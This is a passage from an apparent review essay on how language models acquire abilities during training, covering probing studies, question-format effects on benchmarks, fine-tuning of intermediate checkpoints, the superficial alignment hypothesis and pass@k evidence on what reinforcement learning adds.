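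A selection chosen to rebuild the hidden states accurately kept 73.0% of the components by weight. One chosen to preserve the model's predictions kept 6.6%, and accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points. The states rebuilt from that smaller selection were almost as far from the originals as if each had been replaced with the average state. Much of the variation in a hidden state therefore had little effect on the next token. It may still matter for later tokens, but the experiment didn't test this because it scored one prediction per text.

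Despite the paper's title, Bernas and colleagues do not date when any concept becomes sufficient, and they say that their curves are not onset times. The curves also differ between models. At later checkpoints, keeping only the selected components disturbed predictions more in the three Pythia models but less in one of the EuroBERT models, which fill in missing words instead of continuing a text. The study explains why a probe's success is weak evidence that a model uses the information detected, but it doesn't show whether models start using that information before or after they answer correctly.

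Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, traced when particular features begin to affect subject-verb agreement. They found features shared between checkpoints of Pythia-1B and estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would change if they set each feature to zero. After 1 billion tokens, the influential features included detectors for single words such as "man" and "woman". By the end of training, at 286 billion tokens, more general features had replaced them, such as detectors for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs.

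Accuracy had leveled off by 4 billion tokens, but the features behind it kept changing. A model can therefore answer correctly using word-specific information and later come to rely on more general information. The claim that models understand before they can answer could then be true of the word-specific information but false of the general information. The feature labels are partly subjective, since people assigned them by reading the texts that activated each feature most, and the features' effects are approximations from gradients.

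### Hidden capabilities in image generators

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea that training can give a model an ability before prompts bring it out, in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*. They called this a hidden capability and tested it in small models that generated 32-by-32-pixel images, not in language models. The models trained on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, and had to draw a small blue circle, which they had never seen.

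Given the ordinary input for "small" and "blue", some of the five training runs succeeded almost every time after about 8,000 steps, while others never learned to. When the researchers strengthened the signal for blue inside the network, all five runs succeeded from about 6,000 steps. Exaggerating the color in the input worked from about the same point. Neither method worked much earlier, so the interventions were not just supplying an answer that the model couldn't produce itself.

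To see what the model still lacked, Park and colleagues took the input-processing part of the network from the end of a successful run and put it into earlier checkpoints. With this change, the earlier models drew small blue circles from ordinary input, starting at about the same point in training as the other interventions began to work. So the rest of the network could already draw them by that point, and the remaining training mainly taught the model to connect the input to that ability.

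The same gap appeared with photographs of faces. A model trained without photographs of women wearing hats did not learn to produce them from ordinary input within 2 million steps, but with an intervention it began producing them after about 500,000 steps.

These experiments show clearly that a model can have an ability that its normal input fails to bring out. But they fit the staged account less well than they seem to. The image generator could already produce the right output but did not respond reliably to the request, which is closer to a failure of comprehension than of expression.

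An equivalent result in language models would be an intervention that produces correct answers at a checkpoint where ordinary prompts fail. Zhou's vector did not do this in OLMo-2-7B, and neither did steering in Pythia. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) reports that attempts to steer CrystalCoder toward angry responses had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, then quickly became effective. The timing varied widely between concepts. The anger result concerns tone rather than correct answers, but it shows that an intervention can fail for most of pretraining.

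Baherwani and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the transplant in the image generators. They imposed attention patterns from a later Pythia checkpoint on an earlier one and recovered most of an ability that was about to appear. Like the transplant, this supplied a part that the earlier model had not yet learned.

### A missing step or a missing means of expression?

These results support a modest version of the order claim, that a model encodes some of what an answer requires before it can give that answer. The evidence from the invented language is the strongest, because in several training runs the requested word influences the output before the model can combine the endings. Results from the fact-finding task also suggest this order, but the checkpoints are too far apart to establish it.

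It is much less clear that models encode everything an answer requires while still getting it wrong. A model may encode that a question concerns the second fact without having retrieved "amaranth", or encode two endings without having joined them. If the claim about order covers only such ingredients, it is true but not very surprising, since models can rarely do a task before they can do any of its parts.

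The models had the means to put the answers into words, so a missing step better explains their failures on both tasks. At 17 billion tokens, OLMo-2-7B could already name the foods in the list, but it usually named the wrong one. The Pythia models could write word forms with two endings when the prompt had shown that combination.

Subject-verb agreement is the main exception, because the model needs to know little more than whether the subject is singular or plural to choose between "is" and "are". In that case, the missing part was the connection between the hidden state and the output. For harder questions, the decisive test would be to check whether the hidden states already contain the finished answer, such as *-nak* as the second ending of "wug", at checkpoints where the model still writes the copied form.

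## How question format and task demands delay correct answers

In the previous section, models failed because they could not do a step of the task itself. Other failures come from steps that researchers add when they turn a question into a test. The most common case is the multiple-choice exam, which requires a letter as the answer. A model may be able to pick out the right answer long before it can name the letter beside it.

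### One question in two forms

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for testing language models, uses a school science question that asks whether basalt, iron, magma or quartz makes up most of the Earth's core. In label form, the prompt lists the options with the letters A to D and ends with "Answer:". The model is right if B, the letter for iron, is the most probable of the four. In cloze form, the prompt contains only the question and "Answer:". Researchers add each option in turn, compute the probability of its text and check whether "iron" scores highest.

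Cloze form is close to the text continuation a model does throughout pretraining. Label form adds work, as the Baichuan expression test did, because the model also has to compare the options and match its choice to a letter.

In cloze form, longer options tend to be less probable because each extra token multiplies the total by another number below 1. For example, a four-token option with a probability of 0.5 at each token has a total probability of 0.0625, which is lower than that of a one-token option at 0.1. Researchers therefore often divide the log-probability by the option's length. For options with unusual wording, they may instead compare the option's probability with and without the question. Such corrections don't help with "none of the above", which is meaningless here because the model can't see the other options.

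The better form depends on the task. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) scored 22 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families both ways, without worked examples. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six of the paper's eight tests. MMLU is a set of exam questions on 57 academic and professional subjects.

| Test | Guessing | Label form | Cloze form |
|---|---|---|---|
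| MMLU | 25 | 63.6 | 40.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 77.8 | 41.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 69.4 | 39.7 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 34.4 | 70.8 |
| PIQA | 50 | 60.3 | 78.0 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 58.1 | 65.6 |

Models scored higher in label form on exam-like questions, many of which ask "which of the following" and make little sense without the options. They scored higher in cloze form on the last three tests, where the options continue a text. On HellaSwag, the models were far above chance in cloze form but only nine points above chance in label form. The same models did well with letters on MMLU, so a general difficulty with letters can't explain the drop. Giving the models up to ten worked examples narrowed these differences but didn't remove them.

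Neither form therefore measures only what a model encodes. If a researcher used cloze scores for comprehension and label scores for expression, the same models would show comprehension far ahead of expression on HellaSwag and far behind it on ARC-Challenge.

### When each score rises during pretraining

Gu and colleagues tracked cloze and label scores on MMLU during the training of OLMo-7B-0424, an open base model. Early on, only the cloze score was above chance. The label score began to rise after about 400 billion tokens and eventually overtook the cloze score, which leveled off. Finished base models of different strengths show a similar pattern. On ARC-Challenge, the weakest eight of 15 models scored near chance with labels but above chance in cloze form, while the strongest, Llama3-70B, scored 93.7% with labels and 69.0% in cloze form.

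The delay was longer in the model that Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) describe in *OLMoE*. It has 6.9 billion parameters but uses 1.3 billion of them for each token. Its label score on MMLU began to rise at around 1 trillion tokens, a fifth of the way through pretraining. The two models differ in architecture, size and training text, so the comparison can't show why this one needed more than twice as many tokens.

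A rising cloze score already counts as expression, as it did for the Baichuan models, so the cloze and label curves don't separate comprehension from expression. The label curve shows the model learning a second way to give answers that it could partly give before. A low label score early in training is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks knowledge, but the two curves don't show that the model encoded the knowledge before it could express it in any form.

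In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested OLMo-3-7B on 230 facts, such as the capital of France, at 105 checkpoints. They asked for each fact in six formats, with ten wordings per format, and adjusted the scores for guessing. The formats included completing a sentence such as "The capital city of France is", answering an open question, answering a multiple-choice question and judging whether a statement was true.

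Elhelo and colleagues then tested whether a model that has learned a format can use it to express everything it already knows. If so, a model that can give a fact in one format and can handle a second should be able to give the fact in the second too. This failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 pairs of fact and format they could test, and for 50.3% in a model with 32 billion parameters. Facts that the model first gave by producing the answer, as when filling in a blank, generally carried over to other formats, but facts first given in other formats did not generally carry over to those that require producing the answer.

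Some of those failures probably occurred because the model counted as handling a format once it could reliably give a quarter of the facts in that format, when it might still have been bad at it. But the result makes it unlikely that a model first builds one store of facts and then learns, once and for all, how to report them with a letter.

The same study found small sets of neurons and attention heads that mattered for one fact in one format. For facts about official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off such a set lowered performance on that fact in that format by 29% to 89%. Performance on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. The search procedure favored sets with this property, so the experiment shows that format-specific parts exist, but not that they hold most of what the model encodes about a fact.

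### Label answering before post-training

These findings count against a strict version of the stage claim. OLMo-7B-0424 and the OLMoE base model learned to answer with letters during pretraining, from text that was not arranged as lessons for an assistant. OLMoE's pretraining data consisted of web pages, code, scientific papers, mathematics and encyclopedia text. Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization then raised OLMoE's MMLU score without worked examples only slightly, from 49.8% to 51.9%.

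Weaker models can reach post-training without being able to answer multiple-choice questions by letter. Muennighoff and colleagues put the smaller OLMo-1B through the same two stages, and its MMLU score rose from 25.0%, which is chance level, to 36.7%. The base model had already scored 32.1% in cloze form with five worked examples. Much of the gain could therefore have come from learning to answer with a letter, although the fine-tuning data may also have taught the model some facts. The stage at which a model learns to answer by letter seems to depend on how capable it is after pretraining.

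The Baichuan base model, which followed an exam question with more exam questions, doesn't contradict this, because it was given only an instruction and had to write its own reply. Gu and colleagues gave their models five worked examples and only compared the probabilities of the answer letters. A base model can assign the highest probability to the right letter under those conditions and still fail to answer the question when it has to write a reply.

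### How a model binds an answer to its letter

When a question asks for a label, the model must also match its answer to the right letter, a step researchers call symbol binding. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson and Wingate, 2022) tested this by changing the order of the options. A model that chooses iron when iron is B should still choose iron when it is D, so a model that always answers A fails. The test measures consistency rather than knowledge, since a model that always chose the wrong answer, magma, would pass. Models trained on code did better. Robinson and Wingate suggest that code teaches binding because dictionaries and numbered lists also attach labels to contents.

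Another way to isolate the step is to put the answer in the question. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) uses prompts such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four colors labeled with letters. The model needs no knowledge of corn, so an error suggests that it has trouble with the format.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes multiple-choice answering as a two-stage computation in which the model first selects an option, then binds it to its symbol. It reviews earlier work by Lieberum and colleagues, who found attention heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the correct option. These heads seem to work by position. If the chosen option is second in the list, they promote the second letter. Zhou found something similar in the task with people and foods, where the hidden state identified a fact by its place in the list.

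The pairing of letters and answers changes with every question, so a model can't memorize it and has to work it out from the prompt. Simple copying from the prompt is probably not the obstacle. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *ICLEval*, had models complete a string of random characters that had appeared earlier in the text, and TinyLlama-1.1B reached its best score before 10 billion training tokens. Another task, finding the text that belonged to a given key among many similar keys, is closer to matching an answer with its letter. The model's score on that task didn't peak until 419 billion tokens and stayed unstable afterward.

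The same study compared such skills with exam scores in Baichuan2-7B. The model's average score on the copying and rule-learning tasks barely rose after the first 220 billion of its 2.6 trillion training tokens, while most of its improvement on MMLU came later. Factual knowledge also kept growing throughout pretraining, so the model's late gains on MMLU could reflect greater knowledge as well as better handling of the format.

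A sharper test of the claim about the order of the two stages would look for the first stage at checkpoints where the model still chooses the correct letter no more often than chance. If a probe could identify which option the model favored, and that option was usually right, the model would have the answer but not yet be able to produce the matching letter.

### Task demands in smaller and less trained models

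Hu and Frank studied more generally how much such extra steps lower performance. They tested four abilities, each with one method that adds few demands and one that adds more.

| Ability | Fewer demands | More demands |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a pattern of digits | Compare the probabilities of the listed answers | Write the missing digits |
| Solving trick problems | Compare the correct answer with the tempting one | Write the answer |
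| Predicting a passage's last word | Measure the word's probability after the passage | Ask which word comes next, then measure the same word's probability |
| Judging grammar | Compare the probabilities of two sentences | Ask which of the two sentences is more grammatical |

The tests covered 13 base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The difference between the two methods was generally smaller in larger models, and the trend was statistically significant for every ability except trick problems. In the Pythia models, however, the difference hardly changed with size on several tests.

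Guessing could produce part of this pattern in the first two rows, because a model can choose the right listed answer by luck but can hardly write the right digits that way. Hu and Frank measured the difference in log odds, which are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) for an accuracy *p*. Suppose a model can solve 10% of the problems and guesses between two answers on the rest. It scores 55% when it chooses and 10% when it writes, a difference of 2.4. A model that can solve 80% scores 90% when it chooses and 80% when it writes, a difference of 0.8. The difference shrinks by two thirds, although writing an answer is no harder for the first model than for the second.

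The last two rows avoid this problem because guessing affects both methods equally. The grammar result is fairly weak (*p* = 0.046), and the Pythia and OLMo models were close to chance at every size when asked about grammar directly. Word prediction gives the best evidence because both methods measure the probability of the same word after the same passage, and only one puts the passage inside a question. The gap between these two methods clearly narrowed as models got larger.

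The gap between the two formats also narrowed during training. Hu and Frank tested ten checkpoints of OLMo 7B on digit patterns and word prediction. In the word prediction task, the probability of the last word soon leveled off when the model was given the plain passage, but kept rising when it was asked a question. The model could predict the word from the plain passage well before it could do so when asked, and much of that gap closed during pretraining.

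### Fine-tuning unfinished models

If an unfamiliar format hides an ability, a little practice with the format should reveal the ability. Researchers can test this by fine-tuning checkpoints from the middle of pretraining on a task and comparing each one with the same checkpoint before fine-tuning.

In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned each OLMo-1B checkpoint separately on four tasks, with 6,000 examples per task, and also on a general mixture of instructions. They tested all models with four worked examples in the prompt. The base model had improved during pretraining and then leveled off on some test sets, but it made no progress on others, including MNLI, XSum and BoolQ. In MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In XSum it summarizes a news article, and in BoolQ it answers yes-or-no questions about a passage.

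The table shows how much fine-tuning raised the average score in each group, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Pretraining step | Tasks that improved in pretraining | Tasks that stayed flat |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +0.048 | +0.062 |
| 18,000 | +0.048 | +0.149 |
| 342,000 | +0.004 | +0.286 |
| 505,000 | +0.030 | +0.304 |
| 738,000 | +0.021 | +0.264 |
| End | −0.005 | +0.290 |

For the flat tasks, the same fine-tuning improved scores almost five times as much at step 342,000 as at step 1,000. Pretraining had changed the model in a way that helped with these tasks, although its scores before fine-tuning did not show this. Sun and Dredze write that earlier checkpoints gained more than later ones, but their own numbers contradict this. Further pretraining stopped helping at around step 424,000.

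The researchers conclude that the model learns information it cannot express without fine-tuning. On MNLI, writing the label was certainly part of the difficulty, since the finished base model scored 0% when it had to do so. But the base model needed help with more than naming a label. When the researchers compared only the scores of the three valid labels, it still got just 32.7%, about what guessing gives, while the fine-tuned model reached 79.2%.

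Fine-tuning can also hide abilities. After training on a classification task, the models' scores on writing tasks fell by an average of 61.4%. Training on a writing task left classification scores unchanged, but the base model had already scored at about chance on those tests, so its scores had little room to fall. A failure after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that the checkpoint lacked the ability beforehand.

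### Forecasting an ability from weaker models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used the same procedure to forecast when an ability would appear. They worked with checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and ranked them by pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at prediction. On several tests, accuracy stayed near chance until the loss fell to a certain level and then climbed. They described this as

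score = *B* + *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0)

where *L* is the model's loss, *E* is the loss at which the ability appears, *B* is the score before that point, and *A* is how fast the score rises after it. Fine-tuning raises *E*. If *E* is 1.8 for a model that only sees examples in its prompt and 2.0 after fine-tuning, a checkpoint with a loss of 1.9 is at chance before fine-tuning and above it afterward.

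More fine-tuning data moved the point further toward weaker models. Snell and colleagues fitted a curve to this shift,

*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*

where *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples and *k*, α and *C* are constants to estimate. They then followed the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. Using only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, they predicted when the ability would appear without fine-tuning to within 0.1 nats of loss on all four tests. The predictions worked for models with about four times as much training compute on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, but only about twice as much on the other two tests.

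These forecasts could work only if a model scoring at chance were closer to the ability than an untrained one, so some of what the task requires must build up while the ordinary score is flat. The choice of metric doesn't fully explain the flat scores, because MMLU performance also stayed flat and then rose when measured by the probability of the correct answer.

Despite these forecasts, Snell and colleagues say they don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an existing ability or speeds up a change that pretraining would have made later. Some of the improvement comes instead from fine-tuned models learning which answers are common. Always giving the most common answer in the training data scores 2.6% on GSM8K.

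### Revealing an ability or teaching it

On the first reading, the checkpoint can already do the task, and fine-tuning teaches it which response researchers want. On the second, pretraining gives the model better components, such as more accurate representations of words and sentences, and fine-tuning builds the ability from them. Both readings predict that later checkpoints will do better after the same fine-tuning. Three controls can help distinguish the two readings.

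| Control | If fine-tuning mainly reveals | If fine-tuning mainly teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the amount of data | A few examples give most of the gain. | The gain keeps growing with more examples. |
| Use unrelated questions in the same format | They help almost as much as the real task. | They help little. |
| Use the real questions with random labels | Part of the gain remains. | The gain disappears. |

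The effect of adding data suggests that models learn at least part of the ability from the examples, as well as the format. A model that only had to learn the format should soon stop benefiting from more examples, but in experiments by Snell and colleagues, adding examples made the ability appear in progressively weaker models. The smallest sets that had a visible effect often contained a few hundred examples, which is enough to teach some content as well as a format.

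Sun and Dredze's results on related tests are mixed. Fine-tuning on MNLI also improved scores on other sets of inference questions, so the model had gained, or revealed, something more general than how to answer MNLI questions. Fine-tuning on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that may or may not be paraphrases, raised the finished model's score on PAWS from 55.8% to 87.8% but lowered the checkpoints' scores on other paraphrase tests. If fine-tuning had only uncovered an ability to recognize paraphrases, those scores should have risen too.

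For BoolQ, the model trained on the general instruction mixture instead of BoolQ's own training set, so this is the closest case to a control with unrelated questions. BoolQ is in the group that improved. This fits the idea that fine-tuning revealed an ability, but the mixture is broad and may well contain similar yes-or-no questions.

Later work gives another reason to vary the training data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) discusses fine-tuning every model on a task before comparing them, so that none has an advantage from having already practiced it. But on reasoning tasks, the same base model scored substantially differently depending on which reasoning dataset it was fine-tuned on. The score therefore depends on the training examples as well as the model, and results from a single dataset can't establish how much the model could do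 before fine-tuning.

Results from training on random labels need the most careful interpretation. Random labels let a model learn that the answer to an MNLI question is one of three words, but they also reward it for ignoring the sentences, since the best prediction is a probability of one third for each label. With enough such training, a model that could do the task would learn to guess. If accuracy still improves when the labels are random, that is good evidence that the model already had the ability. If the improvement disappears, the model may have lacked the ability, or the training may have suppressed it. Correct labels on trivial questions, like the one about the color of corn, avoid this problem because they teach the format while still rewarding the right answer.

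## What post-training adds to a pretrained model

With finished base models, as with unfinished ones, the question is whether a little extra training reveals an ability or teaches it. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment teaches it only the format of its replies. This hypothesis leaves even less for post-training to do than the stage claim does, because it implies that a small number of examples should be enough.

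### A thousand examples

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tests the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining. The paper fine-tunes a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and good responses, about 750,000 tokens in all, without preference optimization or reinforcement learning. People compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They rated its replies as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, Bard's 58% of the time, and those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. LIMA also did better than a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

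These ratings show that a strong base model needs few training examples to write replies that people like. They don't show how much the model could do before that training, because the comparison didn't include the base model.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared Llama-2-7b-chat with its base model. They had the chat model answer 1,000 questions, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the reply so far, and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The differences were largest near the start of a reply and mostly involved words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry".

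A prompt called URIAL can get assistant-like replies from base models without further training. It contains a general instruction and three fixed examples of well-styled replies. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or beat the developers' post-trained versions on a set of 1,000 instructions.

The prompting result is better evidence than the token comparison, in which the base model only continued text that the post-trained model had begun. Agreement of 77.7% also means that the two models would choose different tokens at about 45 positions in a 200-token reply, and any of these differences could change what follows.

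### When more examples keep helping

If post-training only taught a format, performance should level off after a few examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing sets of examples for math, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy *P* kept rising with the number of examples *D*, roughly as

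*P* ∝ *D*^(1/*b*)

where *b* is a constant fitted to each model and task. If *b* were 4, for example, doubling the accuracy would take 16 times as many examples.

Their results also show that preference ratings can mislead. Llama-3-8B solved 14.7% of the math problems in GSM8K after fine-tuning on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and 46.5% after fine-tuning on 1,000 GSM8K training problems. Yet when GPT-4o judged the two models' replies using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA-tuned model's replies 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K-tuned model's 0.24% of the time.

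The researchers also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting improved quickly and leveled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling with more data. Fine-tuning therefore changes more than format. The extra examples may not have taught new reasoning, though, since the model may only have become more reliable at steps it could already do.

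One of their results suggests that fine-tuning can bring out what a model already has. They wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after the base model's knowledge cutoff. Fine-tuning on multistep questions that contained no information about those events raised accuracy on direct questions about them from 8% to 32%. The fine-tuning can't have supplied the facts, so the base model must have known, or been able to guess, more of the answers than it gave.

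### How much information a base model needs

Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that the dispute persists because nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "format" precisely. They replace these terms with a quantity called task complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score. If *T* is the task, δ the score and len(*P*) the length of a program *P* in bits, then

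C(*T*, δ) = min { len(*P*) : score(*P*) ≥ δ }

A program that can also use a model's weights, θ, may be much shorter:

C(*T*, δ | θ) = min { len(*P*) : score(*P* with θ) ≥ δ }

Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, many tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. The difference in length is the amount of information the model contains about the task.

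No method can compute the true minimum, so they searched for short programs that work. Each program they find puts an upper limit on the complexity. It consists of a Python script and whatever the script needs to adapt the model, while the model's weights and standard software libraries don't count toward its length. They built programs in three ways:

- Put instructions or examples in the prompt.
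- Store training examples and fine-tune the model on them.
- Store changes to the weights and load them.

The model itself compresses any text that a program stores. A token that the model gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and a token with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Text that the model predicts well therefore takes few bits to store.

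With almost no prompt, the three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised OLMo3-32B to 72.2%. Most of the shortest programs used a prompt. If this one did, the script took up 3,704 bits and the compressed prompt only 654, about the size of 82 letters of plain text. Reaching 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits, 275 times the size of the 4,358-bit program.

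LIMA's success with 1,000 examples is compatible with the steady gains that Raghavendra and colleagues found, because whether post-training looks superficial depends on how high a score is required.

The same method can compare stages of training. When OLMo3-7B had random weights, no program scored above 1.1% on GSM8K. With pretrained weights, the best score was 67.6%, which took a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, making programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training makes it easy to reach the good performance that pretraining made possible.

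Two problems weaken the evidence about post-training. According to the paper, the models' post-training data included training material for both GSM8K and the instruction-following test. The pretrained checkpoints also appear to come from the end of the first training stage. If so, the differences attributed to post-training include the effects of mid-training, which used 150 billion tokens for OLMo3-7B.

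Some of the program lengths are probably much too high as well. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, needed a program of 50 billion bits, about the size of a complete new set of weights, to reach its best pretrained score on GSM8K. But those weights came from fine-tuning on a dataset of only about 30 million bits. A program that stored the dataset and repeated the fine-tuning should reach the same score at less than a hundredth of the length.

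SmolLM3's results also count against the idea that post-training only makes existing performance easier to reach. No program got the pretrained version above 58.4% on GSM8K, but the post-trained version reached 82.8%. Practice on GSM8K and mid-training could explain much of the difference, but in that case they would have added something that the programs couldn't get from the pretrained model.

Retraining only the output layer isn't enough for math problems like those in GSM8K. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as what a model gains from this retraining, and finds that GSM8K requires more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also got low accuracy from this method with OLMo3-7B. A poorly fitted output layer may delay a choice between "is" and "are" early in pretraining, but it can't explain why base models do badly on math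 problems.

### Does reinforcement learning add new solutions?

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so it isn't obvious how it could find a new solution. Training might only make its existing good solutions more frequent, or it might gradually build solutions that the base model would never have written.

Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

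pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. The base model solves A 30% of the time and B 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

Post-training nearly tripled the model's accuracy on a single attempt, but the base model solves more problems when given enough attempts. The number of attempts at which the base model overtakes the post-trained model is called the crossover.

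Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training with rewards from an automatic check of the answer. In math, programming and questions about images, the trained models did better with one attempt, but their starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of math problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes correct solutions more likely without adding new ones, and can even make a model lose some.

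A base model could also reach the right number by faulty reasoning, which becomes more likely with many attempts. A manual check of the hardest GSM8K problems that the models could solve found that the base model had written at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. In a similar check on 50 hard problems in *Steepest Paths First* (2026), however, a model that answered without a separate thinking phase gave the right answer at least once on 48%, but wrote reasoning that a judge accepted on only 16%. On hard problems, pass@k can therefore greatly overstate what a model can work out.

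### Testing the crossovers again

In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Chen Yang (2026) re-tested nine published models and found that most of the crossovers could be due to chance. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine as evidence. The curves crossed for all four, but only one crossover narrowly met the statistical standard, and it no longer did after a correction for testing several models.

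The limit on response length also matters, because a response that runs out of tokens counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the model that DeepScaleR-1.5B was trained from ran out on 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for DeepScaleR. There was no crossover at that limit, but a clear one appeared at 32,000 tokens.

On 1,060 new competition problems with the longer limit, two models with 1.5 billion parameters showed real crossovers and two with 7 billion did not. The losses in the smaller models came from very few problems. Given 128 attempts at each problem, DeepScaleR's starting model solved 33 that DeepScaleR never solved, and without those 33 the crossover disappeared. The reported totals also imply that DeepScaleR solved about 12 problems that its starting model did not.

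Reinforcement learning can have uneven effects across problems. The starting model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the ProRL model solved one problem 105 times and the other zero times. On problems they could no longer solve, the trained models often repeated the same wrong answer. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that, in a simplified mathematical model where each strategy suits only some problems, any update that improves average accuracy makes some problem harder to solve.

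Chen Yang also trained one base model in two ways and gave each version up to 4,096 attempts at each of 3,000 new problems. The models from four reinforcement learning runs fell behind the base model after about 200 attempts per problem and finally solved 10 to 17 fewer problems, though only one of these crossovers was statistically clear. A version fine-tuned on written solutions solved 24 more than the base model. Yue and colleagues also found that training on a stronger model's solutions could expand the range of problems a model can solve. Training on outside solutions seems to add abilities more readily than rewarding the model's own attempts.

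Reinforcement learning also improves different things depending on whether the starting model already finishes its answers. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from, on physics and math. When the starting model often ran out of tokens, most of the change came from how often the trained model finished in time. When the starting model already finished, the trained model was right more often. Solving problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, 3.5% still fit that description after more attempts or a reading of the solutions.

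These gains can depend on a small number of words. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base solve 120 competition problems, but replaced its next token with the trained model's first choice whenever the two models' first choices differed. These replacements, at about 4% of positions, raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" raised accuracy to 13.2%.

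The base model could therefore write 96% of a good solution. But the trained model chose the other 4% based on the problem and the solution so far, so the experiment doesn't show that the base model knew which choices to make. When the base model's own first choices were used in the same positions, after the same opening word, accuracy was only 14.7%. The result also weakens the token comparison from Llama-2, because a model that agrees with its trained version on most tokens may still differ on the ones that determine whether an answer is right.

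### The best evidence for new abilities

*KARL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning gave a search agent abilities its base model lacked. The trained agent's average best score in two attempts was higher than the base model's in sixteen. But training could produce this result just by making the agent more reliable on problems the base model could already solve. If training raised the chance of solving each problem from 10% to 60% per attempt, the trained agent would solve 84% of the problems in two attempts and the base model 81% in sixteen, even though the base model would solve them all given enough attempts.

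A more convincing test uses problems that the base model never solves. Ordinary reinforcement learning gets stuck on these because the reward provides no signal when every attempt fails, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) got around this in some families of programming problems by first giving credit for partial progress and only later requiring a fully correct program. After long exploration, the model suddenly learned to solve problems that the base model had failed to solve in many attempts, such as 128.

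A model that fails a problem 128 times may still be able to solve it. If it succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts, it has an 88% chance of failing all 128. Even so, going from almost never succeeding to succeeding regularly is hard to describe as a change of format.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled everything the model had seen, so they could be more certain about what post-training added. They pretrained small models on artificial arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was correct.

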